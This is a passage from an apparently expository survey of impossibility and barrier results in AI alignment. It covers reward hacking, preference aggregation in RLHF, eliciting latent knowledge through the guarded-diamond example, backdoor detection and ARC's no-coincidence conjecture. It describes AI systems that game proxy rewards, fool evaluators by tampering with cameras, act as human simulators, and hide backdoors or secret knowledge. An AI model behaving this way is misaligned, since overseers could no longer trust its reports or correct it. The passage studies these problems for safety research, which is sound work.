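A method can also look at more than behavior. In one of the paper's examples, Alice holds a very strong poker hand that only one unlikely hand could beat. Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and trust the odds, or she may be in love with Bob, take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand, and want him to win. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read her code to see whether she estimates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behavior. But they would need to know what the variables in the code stand for,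 and working that out for a human brain is a hard problem in itself.

Knowing the correct reward function doesn't make an agent respect people's decisions. If Anna values fruit but is tempted by cake, an agent that maximizes her reward does better by taking the choice away from her.

### What data can tell apart

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much a method that assumes a particular planner can infer about what people value from each of several kinds of data. The results hold when the data are unlimited and people behave exactly as the method assumes.

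| Data | What remains unknown about the rewards |
|---|---|
| Optimal behavior | Everything except which actions are best |
| Behavior with random errors | How an action's average reward is divided among its possible results, and bonuses that cancel out over time |
| Comparisons of short pieces of behavior, with random errors | Only rewards for events that cannot happen |
| The same comparisons without errors | The scale, and in some environments everything except the order |

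Errors can make data more informative. Suppose option A is worth 3 and option B is worth 1. A person who never errs always chooses A, which shows only that A is better. In the standard model of random errors, the probability of choosing A is

e^(βa) / (e^(βa) + e^(βb)),

where a and b are the values of the options and β measures how reliable the person is. For β = 1 the probability is 88%, and an observer who sees this frequency can work out that the difference is 2. But an observer who wrongly assumes β = 2 concludes that the difference is 1.

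Knowing only the order in which someone ranks the options is often not enough to tell which gambles they should prefer. With rewards of 0, 1 and 3, an even gamble between the worst and the best option is worth 1.5, which is better than the middle option. With rewards of 0, 2 and 3, the order is the same, but the middle option is better than the gamble.

The remaining uncertainty is often harmless if the AI system works in the environment where it learned the rewards, because most of these kinds of data are enough to find the best behavior there. Comparisons without errors are the exception. But the uncertainty can matter in a new environment. Suppose a delivery route ends at the front door or the back door with equal probability. Rewards of 5 and 5 for the two doors have the same average as rewards of 10 and 0, so a person would choose the same route in either case. If that route always ends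 at the back door in another building, it is worth 5 in the first case and 0 in the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that when rewards depend on where an action leads, the value of an action inferred from behavior can be any number wherever the action's results have different probabilities than before. Data from several environments can reduce the uncertainty.

These results complement the planner theorem by showing what one can learn if the assumed planner is correct. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations rarely fit the standard models.

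### Language models as a source of assumptions

Language models might supply the missing assumptions, because they learn from a vast amount of text in which people explain what they and others want, regret and consider foolish. *From Weights to Words* (2026) reports that language models reliably give reasonable explanations when asked to explain a choice in text. A model asked about Anna could presumably suggest temptation, and would probably not suggest that she is anti-rational.

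The same paper describes an important limit. Developers usually align language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce outputs with a high predicted reward. This training adjusts the model's parameters to fit the choices, but nothing ensures that the adjustments match the explanation the model would give in words. Models sometimes draw conclusions from such data that no person would consider reasonable.

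*Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to help a robot learn from demonstrations that come with spoken or written instructions. The instructions and demonstrations can clarify each other, but language is too ambiguous to be a reliable signal by itself, according to the paper. The method also relies on the standard assumption that people are rational apart from random errors, which the language model supplements but does not replace.

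None of this refutes the planner theorem, because speaking and writing are also behavior. Someone who says "I shouldn't have had the cake" could be anti-rational in speech as well. A language model that takes the sentence at face value relies on an assumption learned from how people normally interpret each other. That assumption is probably a good one for everyday subjects like lunch, but the evidence so far doesn't show that training preserves it in unfamiliar situations.

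### When optimizing an imperfect reward can backfire

A learned reward function will rarely match exactly what people want. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when it is safe to optimize such a proxy. They call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

For example, suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would get 1 instead of 2. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom never ranks a worse outcome above a better one, as long as the robot can only clean each room or leave it alone.

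Once the robot can act at random, the second proxy is hackable too. Suppose the robot changes its probabilities of cleaning the three rooms as follows:

| | Attic | Bedroom | Kitchen | Average proxy reward | Average value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| After | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The proxy improves while the result gets worse for the owner. The general theorem holds for the same reason. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. If two such sums have different weights, a small change in behavior can usually raise one and lower the other. The only exceptions are when one reward function gives every policy the same total, or when both rank all policies in the same order. Two reward functions are therefore unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may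 choose actions at random) only in these two cases. The paper's abstract mentions only the first.

Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help. But with a finite list of policies, every reward function has a useful unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the original proof relies on a condition the theorem doesn't state, which excludes lists where the policies' action frequencies all lie on one line. It also proves a similar theorem for agents that know the correct reward but plan with an inaccurate model of the world. Even a finite list of policies may not protect these agents, but they can plan safely up to a certain number of steps ahead if small losses are acceptable.

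The hacking theorem is an impossibility theorem. If the policy set is large enough, no imperfect proxy, whether designed or learned, can guarantee that every improvement in its score is harmless. So a reward function for a narrow task, such as cleaning, will always be hackable relative to everything people care about.

The standard is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues say, because a single pair of policies is enough to make a reward hackable, even if the difference between them is tiny or training would never find them. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable because it ranks washing dishes above solving climate change, but no robot will discover how to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. A hackable reward therefore won't necessarily be hacked. In experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues, hacking happened in five of nine settings with deliberately imperfect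 rewards. Developers can also limit how strongly they optimize the proxy, or check the resulting policy before using it.

### Combining the preferences of many people

The discussion so far has assumed a single person to learn from, but RLHF usually combines comparisons from many people, who may disagree. Suppose three people rank three answers as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward function can agree with all three majorities, because A would need a higher reward than B, B than C, and C than A.

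Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that this problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF. Suppose there are at least three options, people may rank them in any way, and the rule for combining their rankings meets three conditions:

- **Pareto:** if everyone prefers A to B, so does the combined ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** how the combined ranking orders A and B depends only on how people order A and B.
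- **Transitivity:** if the combined ranking puts A above B and B above C, it puts A above C.

The combined ranking must then always follow one particular person's preferences. The same paper also uses Amartya Sen's theorem that a rule accepting all possible preferences and meeting the Pareto condition can respect the individual rights of at most one person. These are rights to decide certain matters alone, such as what to read.

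RLHF avoids Arrow's conclusion by violating independence. As *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) explains, the standard reward model ranks options by their Borda count if it is flexible enough to assign any reward to any option. With three options, the Borda count gives 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place. Suppose three people rank A > B > C and two rank B > C > A:

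- A gets 3 · 2 = 6 points.
- B gets 3 · 1 + 2 · 2 = 7 points.
- C gets 2 · 1 = 2 points.

The reward model ranks B first, although a majority prefers A to B and A to C. If nobody had been asked about C, A would have beaten B 3 to 2. Developers who choose which outputs people compare can therefore change which output gets the highest reward, perhaps without realizing it.

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule can meet all of its conditions, and the usual reply is that a practical system need not meet them all. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that weakening the conditions leaves many usable rules. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) adds that RLHF differs from voting in ways that can change how the classical theorems apply. Voters in an election rank a few known candidates, while a reward model has to score outputs that nobody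 has seen yet.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists several methods that make the rule for combining preferences explicit, though some are still far from established practice. One trains the model to serve the least satisfied group as well as possible. Another, called maximal lotteries, picks options at random, with probabilities set so that no other option would beat the result by a majority on average. For the cycle of A, B and C, it picks each with a probability of 1/3. Developers can still combine preferences despite the theorems, but any rule they choose will lack something that people would want from it.

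### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

Even if people's preferences were compatible, communicating them would take effort. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, measures this effort in bits. N agents, some human and some AI, consider M objectives, each of which assigns a value between 0 and 1 to every possible state of the world. The agents start with different beliefs, exchange messages, and stop when their estimates of each objective's expected value differ by at most ε with high probability.

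Nayebi proves that in the worst case, every method of communication needs at least on the order of

M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits. This holds even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Nayebi concludes that it is intractable to encode all human values, and recommends agreeing on a small set, such as the values behind corrigibility.

The formula alone doesn't support such a strong conclusion. For two agents, a million objectives and ε = 0.001, it gives about 40 million bits, or five megabytes, if the constant factor is 1. The amount of communication becomes prohibitive only if the number of objectives is astronomical, for instance if each of 2^100 states of the world needs its own objective. The bound also concerns the hardest possible objectives. Human values overlap a great deal, so agreement on one may make it easier to agree on the next.

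A stronger bound also depends on the number of states D and on a measure ν of how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are:

M · N² · (Dν + log(1/ε)).

For two agents, one objective, ν = 0.1 and 2^40 states, this is about 440 billion bits. However, the bound is closer to a barrier than to a general limit, because it covers only methods in which the agents first work out a common set of initial beliefs and no single bit changes anyone's beliefs by more than a fixed factor. If the agents start with the same beliefs, ν is 0 and the term with D disappears. A language model trained on human writing may start with beliefs fairly close to people's, which would make ν small, but nobody has measured ν for such models.

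Nayebi answers the common objection that real people and AI systems are not ideal reasoners by arguing that this makes matters worse, since what is hard for ideal agents should be at least as hard for real ones. In support, Nayebi considers two agents that have to estimate each other's beliefs by sampling. With a single objective, the same initial beliefs and a very loose standard of agreement, the upper limit on the number of steps for one particular method has about 19 trillion digits. Because this is only an upper limit for that method, it doesn't show that the agents need that long.

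Nayebi does prove a lower bound for this kind of method. Some pairs of agents need on the order of e^D samples, which is about 10^43 for only 100 states. Nayebi infers that reward hacking is inevitable in large environments, because sampling will miss rare but harmful states. In the example behind the bound, however, the agents' beliefs differ by only about e^(−D), so their disagreement matters only if an extremely unlikely event is also extremely important. Nayebi advises concentrating tests on the states where mistakes would do the most damage, which developers can do without covering every state if they know which states those are.

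## Counterexamples and conjectures on eliciting latent knowledge

Developers often don't know in advance which states are dangerous, but a capable AI system might. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, even where people cannot check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group.

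### The guarded diamond

In the report's main example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault. It controls many machines that can stop robbers, and people watch the room through a camera. One part of the system, the predictor, uses a video of the room and a planned sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions that lead to a predicted video people would approve of. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge only the video.

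The search may therefore pick a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake or tampers with the camera, so that the video still looks fine. Extra cameras help only until the system finds a plan that defeats them too. But to predict the video correctly, the predictor almost certainly had to represent the swap or the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

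Developers can train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, but this could produce at least two different reporters. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and reports where it is. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

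| Case | Reliable human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door holds and the robber leaves | In the room | In the room | In the room |
| The robber takes the diamond in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| The robber clumsily tapes a photo over the lens and takes the diamond | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| The robber leaves a perfect fake | None | Gone | In the room |

Both reporters fit every label that people can reliably supply and disagree only in the last case, the one that matters. As with Anna's lunch, the data don't determine the answer. If the fake fools a labeler into labeling the last case "in the room", the human simulator fits the data better than the direct translator.

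### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues work on ELK through a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker describes a possible world where it would produce a bad reporter. The breaker must specify how the predictor works in that world and how people label the data. The builder can reply that the description is inconsistent, or that training would still produce the good reporter. If neither reply works, the builder needs a new strategy. The breaker's world doesn't have to be likely, because ARC wants a strategy that works however training shapes the model.

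The builder might begin with better labels. Suppose a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the result. If the camera software has 100 weaknesses and the operator exploits number 9, an observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 will miss the attack. A reporter that imitates observers then scores badly. The breaker replies with a reporter that checks all 100 weaknesses, which fits the operator's labels but still misses an attack based on physics that no human knows.

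AI assistants could teach people the missing physics. Even if debate and similar methods worked perfectly for this, the breaker could reply that acquiring knowledge by training a neural network may take far fewer resources than doing science. ARC wants a strategy that needs only slightly more resources than training the vault system itself, and within that limit people might never catch up with what the system knows.

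The builder next proposes searching directly for the model of the world that would let people make the best predictions. But that model may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", and then people could not use it to label anything. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, and concentrate on finding the right translation between the model's concepts and people's.

### Penalties for complexity and for slowness

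Better labels did not seem to be enough, so Christiano and colleagues looked for penalties that depend on how a reporter works internally. If two reporters fit the labels equally well, even a small penalty determines which one training selects.

A penalty on complexity seems to favor the direct translator, because the human simulator has to contain everything people believe about the world, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary. If the simulator takes a billion bits to write down and the translator takes a million, the penalty selects the translator.

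The breaker's counterexample is a larger predictor. The human simulator stays the same size, but the translator may have to grow as the predictor's concepts become more different from human ones. If the predictor describes the room as atoms or fields, even "how many people are here?" needs a long chain of definitions. Once the translator passes a billion bits, the same penalty selects the simulator. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example can't grow forever, since the physical world has finite complexity, but other mismatches could have the same effect.

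A penalty on computing time looks more promising, but it can favor the human simulator when the predictor is large. To answer one question, the simulator has to reason through a human's whole picture of the world, while the translator might just look the answer up. If the predictor has 10^13 variables and the answer depends on most of them, though, looking it up takes around 10^13 steps. A simulator that needs 10^12 steps, whatever the size of the predictor, would be faster.

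This second counterexample has a gap. Some inferences, such as decoding an encrypted message, are far too hard to carry out exactly, so a simulator that does its best might use more and more time. The translator, however, can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. The breaker must therefore assume that the training data contain no problems where this gives the translator a large enough advantage. Encrypted messages might not help, because both reporters might fail to decode them. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever dataset would make the penalty work, and left the idea open.

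### How close the list comes to a barrier

According to the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, every strategy considered up to then failed in some case, though such cases may never come up in practice. The center offered prizes for new strategies. In one round, it evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them.

Sometimes one counterexample defeated many proposals. Several people suggested telling the two reporters apart with extra tasks that involve predicting humans. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a human simulator so scrambled that it performs badly on these tasks and doesn't help anyone else predict people. If simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating, the scrambled simulator is still simpler and faster than a translator, so the proposed tests cannot tell them apart.

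This counterexample comes fairly close to a barrier theorem, because it covers a whole category and describes something like a test world. But the category has no exact boundary, so nobody can prove that the counterexample covers all of it. The goal is also imprecise, because it requires that a model never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal definition of knowledge. They rely instead on informal signs, such as a feature of the model's computation that tracks the fact in question and improves the model's predictions. Such signs are enough for people to agree that the model knew the diamond was fake, but not enough for a theorem about all training strategies.

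The counterexamples are more like the failed attempts on P versus NP before 1975 than the theorem of Baker and colleagues, because each one rules out a particular proposed strategy. Christiano and colleagues did not think they were stuck, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%. They wrote that nobody had found a counterexample that cleanly captures a fundamental difficulty, and that finding one would be major progress.

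### A formal version of the problem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) supplies some of the missing definitions. It represents the world as a causal diagram, a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. A question names a variable, and an answer gives a value for it. An answer is honest if no other value is more probable in the agent's model, given what the agent observes. Suppose an agent reads measurements of temperature, rain and wind, and somebody asks it whether the sun was shining. If its model gives sunshine a probability of 70%, "yes" is the honest answer, even if the day was cloudy.

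An agent is robustly capable if it acts optimally under every change in conditions. The counterpart of the human simulator is an agent that always gives the answer its evaluator would consider most likely. Friedl and colleagues prove two theorems about it:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest.
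- Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. A training strategy that is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable in training may then produce the simulator instead of an honest agent.

Despite the paper's title, the second result is a barrier theorem. The technique family consists of strategies that are indifferent between capable agents, and the test world includes conditions outside training in which the evaluator errs. The proof is that two agents with different goals can both be optimal in training, so a strategy that doesn't distinguish between them may output either. Strategies that penalize complexity or computing time do distinguish between them, so they fall outside the family.

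The theorem makes precise the point illustrated by the two reporters, that correct labels alone do not guarantee honesty. It doesn't show that dishonesty is likely, because real training methods find some solutions more easily than others, and nobody has shown which reporter they would favor. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers use the same variables. This excludes ontology mismatch, which Christiano and colleagues regarded as a crucial part of the problem.

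### When hidden behavior is detectable

A system that reports falsely only in rare cases has hidden behavior. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Xu used a game to study when such behavior is detectable even in principle. An attacker receives a function and a randomly chosen input, the trigger, and must change the function's output on the trigger while leaving it the same on almost all other inputs. The defender then receives either the original function with an ordinary random input or the altered function with its trigger, and must say which.

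Functions with little flexibility are easy to defend. One example is the class of functions that output 1 above some cutoff and 0 below it. To change the output on the trigger, the attacker has to move the cutoff past it, which also changes the output on every input in between. If the attacker may change the output on only 1% of inputs, the trigger must be very close to the cutoff, and at most 2% of all inputs are close enough.

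Christiano and colleagues showed that when the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends essentially on the VC dimension of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s. The cutoff functions have VC dimension 1, because no cutoff gives 1 on a smaller input and 0 on a larger one. They also proved that a defender with limited time can detect backdoors whenever the class can be learned efficiently, and sometimes even when it can't. However, standard ideas in cryptography imply that hidden behavior in general programs can escape every efficient test.

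The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) describes a plan to watch training and record new structure as it enters the model, because examining a finished model may be hopeless in the worst case.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

This plan assumes that surprising behavior always has an explanation in a model's structure. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a similar principle, that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, people would expect to find out why. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned Gowers's principle into a formal conjecture about circuits.

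A circuit is reversible if every gate gives different outputs for different inputs, so that one can run it backwards. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time program V, which receives C and an advice string π, such that

1. for every C with property P, there is an advice string π of length polynomial in the size of C for which V(C, π) = 1, and
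2. for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

Property P would be an extraordinary coincidence in a circuit without structure. For n = 10, 2^20 inputs end in ten zeros. If their outputs were random, each would end in ten zeros with probability 1/1,024, so we would expect 1,024 such outputs. The probability of getting none is about e^(−1024), or 10^(−445). But some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones. The advice string would contain such a reason, and V would check it.

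V does not have to be right every time. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n without any visible pattern. Only 2^n combinations of those 2n bits end in n zeros, so the circuit has property P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept every such circuit that has P, and the only visible reason for a circuit to have P is that its first n bits stay the same. V will therefore probably also accept some that lack P.

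If V also had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Any ordinary circuit D with n inputs can be turned into a reversible circuit that leaves the last n bits of its input unchanged if D outputs 1 on the first n bits, and flips them otherwise. This new circuit has property P exactly when D never outputs 1, and deciding whether D ever outputs 1 is as hard as any problem in coNP.

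If the conjecture is true, V is a kind of proof checker for plausible arguments. ARC would like to explain in a similar way why a trained neural network predicts its training data so much better than a random one. The conjecture would only be a first step, because it concerns circuits, gives no method for finding the advice, and does not require the advice to describe structure in any natural sense. Even if a program can check an explanation, people may not be able to use it to determine whether the diamond is there.

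If the conjecture is false, then for every such V, some circuit with property P has no short explanation that V would accept. The Alignment Research Center writes that a refutation might make it lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change direction, unless the refutation relied only on a flaw in the conjecture's wording. A refutation would come close to a barrier for this whole approach, although trained networks could still be easier to explain than the worst circuits.

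Such a refutation is probably far off. NP = coNP implies the conjecture, provided that at least 99% of random reversible circuits lack property P, as theorists expect. Refuting the conjecture would therefore prove that NP differs from coNP, and hence that P differs from NP, so all three barriers around P versus NP would apply to the argument. The conjecture may also be impossible to prove. ARC suspects that, if true, it is independent of the usual axioms, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, a post on the Alignment Forum, shows that under a plausible extra assumption the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

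### A conjecture that AI refuted

ARC has since turned to a more concrete goal. Developers usually estimate how often a model fails by testing it on random inputs. If a catastrophic failure occurs on one input in a billion, a million tests have only a 0.1% chance of finding it. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) propose that one can always estimate a computation's average output from its structure at least as well as by random sampling. They call this the matching sampling principle.

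The Alignment Research Center (ARC) requires the estimate to be "mechanistic", a term it explains only informally. A mechanistic estimate must never assume that unseen cases resemble those already seen. In ARC's example, a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 otherwise, and the task is to estimate the average score of the numbers up to 2^30. If 520 of 1,000 random numbers score +1 and 480 score −1, sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000 = 0.04. A mechanistic estimate starts from the assumption that the scores are balanced and unrelated, and corrects it only for the numbers examined. This gives 40/2^30, which is almost zero. ARC expects that if the assumption is wrong, someone can point out a reason, which the estimate can then take into account.

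An informal principle is hard to prove or refute, so ARC looked for a formal substitute. An estimate from m random samples has an average squared error proportional to 1/m, and the sum of these errors over all m grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimate always does slightly better, so that the sum stays finite. Researchers found such estimates for several problems, including the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random 3-SAT formula.

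In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they verified in Lean. It disproves the version of the conjecture that concerns queries to a random oracle, and means the main version is very likely false. Unlike the counterexamples from the builder-breaker game, it refutes an exact statement. It does not refute the matching sampling principle, and Hilton and colleagues describe it as only a small setback for ARC's agenda.

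The work on the conjecture had taken about a person-year. Hilton and colleagues now think it was a strategic mistake to put so much effort into a formal problem that AI would soon have a good chance of solving. They have moved toward conceptual work, where much is still undefined. ARC also hopes to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reason, such as when the camera shows a diamond because someone has tampered with the camera. According to the June 2026 account, nobody had yet stated this goal as a well-defined conjecture.

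### Experiments on trained models

Experimenters don't need a definition of knowledge if they put the knowledge into the model themselves. Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to answer questions from 12 datasets correctly, except when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, where the models made systematic errors. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognize correct answers. They measured how well a score separates true answers from false ones. On this measure, the best probe recovered 89% of the difference between the truthful and untruthful settings, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. These 2024 results are some evidence that a method trained on easy questions can recognize correct answers to harder ones.

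In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying they had it. One family gave advice that fitted the user's gender but claimed not to know it. Another gave hints about a secret word without revealing it. An AI auditor tried to guess the secret using various techniques. One of the most effective was to write the first words of a reply and let the model continue, which requires no access to the model's internals.

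Adam Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions in plain English about another model's internal activity. They tested these "activation oracles" against earlier methods on four tasks, such as uncovering what a model had learned in additional training, and the oracles did best on three. An activation oracle is much like the reporter Christiano and colleagues had in mind, since it turns internal activity into answers.

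In all three experiments, the researchers knew the right answer, so they could tell whether a method worked. They also chose secrets that people can easily express, such as a word or a gender. The models had learned from human text and probably represented these concepts in an accessible form. If so, a direct translator is short and fast, so the counterexamples to both penalties don't arise. The breaker's cases, by contrast, involve facts that no labeler can check and concepts that people may not have.

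Hard questions whose answers the researchers withhold would not fully close this gap, because the human simulator also answers correctly whenever people could work out the truth. A stronger test would use facts that become checkable only later. Friedl and colleagues mention Neptune, whose position astronomers had calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846 Johann Galle found the planet with a telescope, about one degree from where they had predicted. A reporter could make similar predictions about facts that nobody can yet observe. Success would be evidence that the reporter is not a human simulator, but only for the kinds of facts that people can eventually check.

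## What the cases share and where they differ

Five of the nine cases in this table come from mathematics and four from AI alignment.

| Case | Target | Technique family | Test world or conflicting consequence | Conditional? | Known escape | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relativization | Settle P versus NP | Proofs that work with every oracle | One oracle with P = NP, another with P ≠ NP | No | Arithmetization | Turned many people toward circuits |
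| Natural proofs | Show that an NP problem needs superpolynomial circuits | Proofs from a constructive, large and useful property | Broken pseudorandom functions | Yes | Diagonalization | Discouraged work on circuits |
| Algebrization | Settle P versus NP | Relativizing steps and known uses of arithmetization | Oracles with low-degree extensions | No | Using more of a circuit's structure | Mostly new definitions and further barriers |
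| Matrix multiplication | Lower the bound on ω | Methods with one fixed starting tensor | A cap on the independent multiplications a tensor yields | No | A sequence of growing tensors | Little |
| VP versus VNP | Prove VP ≠ VNP | Algebraically natural proofs | An efficient equation for all of VP | Yes | Probably diagonalization | Unclear |
| Debate | Check a long argument with few human judgements | Protocols that only query human judgement | A judge with some rarely queried answers changed | No | Further assumptions about human judgement | Too early to tell |
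| Corrigibility | A useful agent that leaves its off switch alone | Agents whose preferences meet Thornley's conditions | A situation where the agent can influence the button and cares about the result | No, but "useful" is undefined | Incomplete preferences | Led to training agents that are neutral about run length |
| Value specification | Infer what a person wants | Methods that use only behavior | A person who acts the same but wants the opposite | Only if the method also prefers simple explanations | Assumptions about how people err | Unclear |
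| Eliciting latent knowledge | A reporter that says what the model knows | Training that is indifferent between capable agents | Conditions outside training where the evaluator errs | No | Penalties on complexity or time, which may not work | Too early to tell |

In all five mathematical cases, someone has used the escape to prove a theorem that the technique family could not, or probably could not, prove. The escapes in alignment are mostly assumptions and design ideas, partly because they depend on a different kind of fact. A proof that gets past relativization uses a fact that is true of real computation but false in the test world, for example that a verifier can see the gates of a formula. Theorists can prove such facts. To get past the debate barrier, a designer needs a fact about people, for example that the result stays the same when 1% of their answers are wrong. Only experiments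 can establish this, and it may be true for some questions and false for others.

The test worlds also differ in how realistic they are. Nobody thinks real computers have access to the oracle that Baker and colleagues built, but a real judge could easily have a few mistaken beliefs that a debate almost never touches.

Barriers seem to redirect work when researchers can give up the property a barrier depends on without losing most of their other tools. Theorists could study gates instead of black boxes, and Thornley could drop completeness. Largeness is harder to avoid, which may be why the natural proofs barrier discouraged people. Matrix multiplication doesn't fit this pattern, probably because the old tensor still gave small improvements.

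### Exact statements and earlier successes

Each of the three barriers around P versus NP came from studying successful proofs. Baker and colleagues had the theorems showing that programs can solve more problems when given more time. Razborov and Rudich had a decade of lower bounds for restricted circuits, and Aaronson and Wigderson had IP = PSPACE and its consequences. They could name a property and check whether the known proofs had it. The statement to be proved was also exact, so there was no dispute about whether it failed in a test world.

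Alignment mostly lacks both an agreed core of theorems and a formal statement of its goal. In October 2026 Aaronson, who was teaching a new course on alignment theory at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote that there is "no core of nontrivial theorems considered canonical by the field". He therefore runs the course as a discussion seminar. Its reading list combines theorems on the off-switch game, backdoors and debate with essays, company documents and a report on a security incident. A year earlier, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, he had pointed out that theorems like IP = PSPACE can help verify a claim only if it is stated mathematically. He asked whether formalizing "this AI will be nice" isn't about 90% of the problem.

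Other researchers hold that alignment has exact targets, including worst-case ones. The no-coincidence conjecture is the best example. Aaronson describes a version for neural networks that take 2n bits and output n numbers. An input is called catastrophic if all n outputs are negative. A random network should have many catastrophic inputs. Christiano conjectures that if a network has none, some short certificate shows with about 99% confidence that the network is not random.

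Aaronson doubts this, because a network could avoid catastrophic inputs for a reason too obscure to write down. But he likes that the question has an answer. He and John Dunbar, an undergraduate, worked out which networks the question makes sense for. Each artificial neuron applies an activation function to its input, and with some of these functions a random network gives nearly the same output for every input. For networks exponentially wider than they are deep, Aaronson and Dunbar proved that the outputs for different inputs are uncorrelated exactly when the activation function averages 0 over normally distributed inputs. The common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0, averages about 0.4, so it meets this condition only after that average is subtracted.

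Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, proposes the agreement between humans and AI systems described earlier as a common target for many approaches. Debate corresponds to exact agreement between two agents, and the off-switch game is another special case. For two ideal agents, one objective and D possible states, the number of messages needed is at most on the order of

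D + 1/(ε²δ²),

where ε is the permitted difference and δ the permitted probability of failure. With 1,000 states and ε = δ = 0.1, this is about 11,000 messages if the constant factor is 1.

Both targets are precise enough for a barrier theorem, but their connection to safety is weak. Two agents can agree on the value of a badly chosen objective, and a certificate that a network isn't random may not help people decide whether to deploy it. A proof of P ≠ NP would settle the original question, while a theorem about a substitute for alignment still needs an informal argument that the substitute is the right one.

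### Theorems about all programs

Some impossibility results cover every program, so they don't need a precise description of AI systems. Most of these rely on Rice's theorem from 1953, which concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

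Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply this to alignment. They assume that a judge function can already tell whether an output is acceptable for a given input, and call a program aligned if all its outputs are. The informal version of their proof is as follows:

1. Suppose a verifier V correctly decides whether any program is aligned.
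2. Write a program M that runs V on M's own code.
3. If V answers "aligned", M gives an unacceptable output. If V answers "misaligned", M gives only acceptable ones.

V is wrong about M in both cases, so no such verifier exists.

The same argument shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it adds two numbers correctly. Programmers can still prove that a particular adding program is correct, because they write it in a way that makes the proof possible. M is designed only to make V fail, and no developer has to build it.

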